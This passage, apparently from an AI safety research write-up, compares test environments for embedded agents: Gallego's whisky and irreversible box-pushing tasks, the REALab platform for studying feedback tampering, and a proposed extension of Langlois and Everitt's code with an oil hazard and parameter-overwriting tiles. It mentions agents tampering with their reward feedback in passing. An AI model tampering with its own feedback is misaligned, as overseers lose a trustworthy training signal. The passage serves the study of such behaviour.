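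Other test suites include both self-damage and external hazards but do not match the two. Gallego tested language models in one environment where an agent can drink whisky and another where it can push a box irreversibly into a corner. The agent's reward reflects the time it wastes when drunk but omits a 10-point penalty for pushing the box into the corner. A model could therefore learn about the whisky more easily than about the box for reasons unrelated to embeddedness. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built *REALab*, a platform for embedded agents, to study feedback tampering rather than self-damage.

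A small version of the experiment would take little new work because Langlois and Everitt have published their code. An experimenter could add an oil hazard by moving the code that randomizes moves from the agent's side of the program to the room's. The tiles that overwrite a robot's parameters and the test with fatal harm would be harder to build, and a practical obstacle could still appear there.
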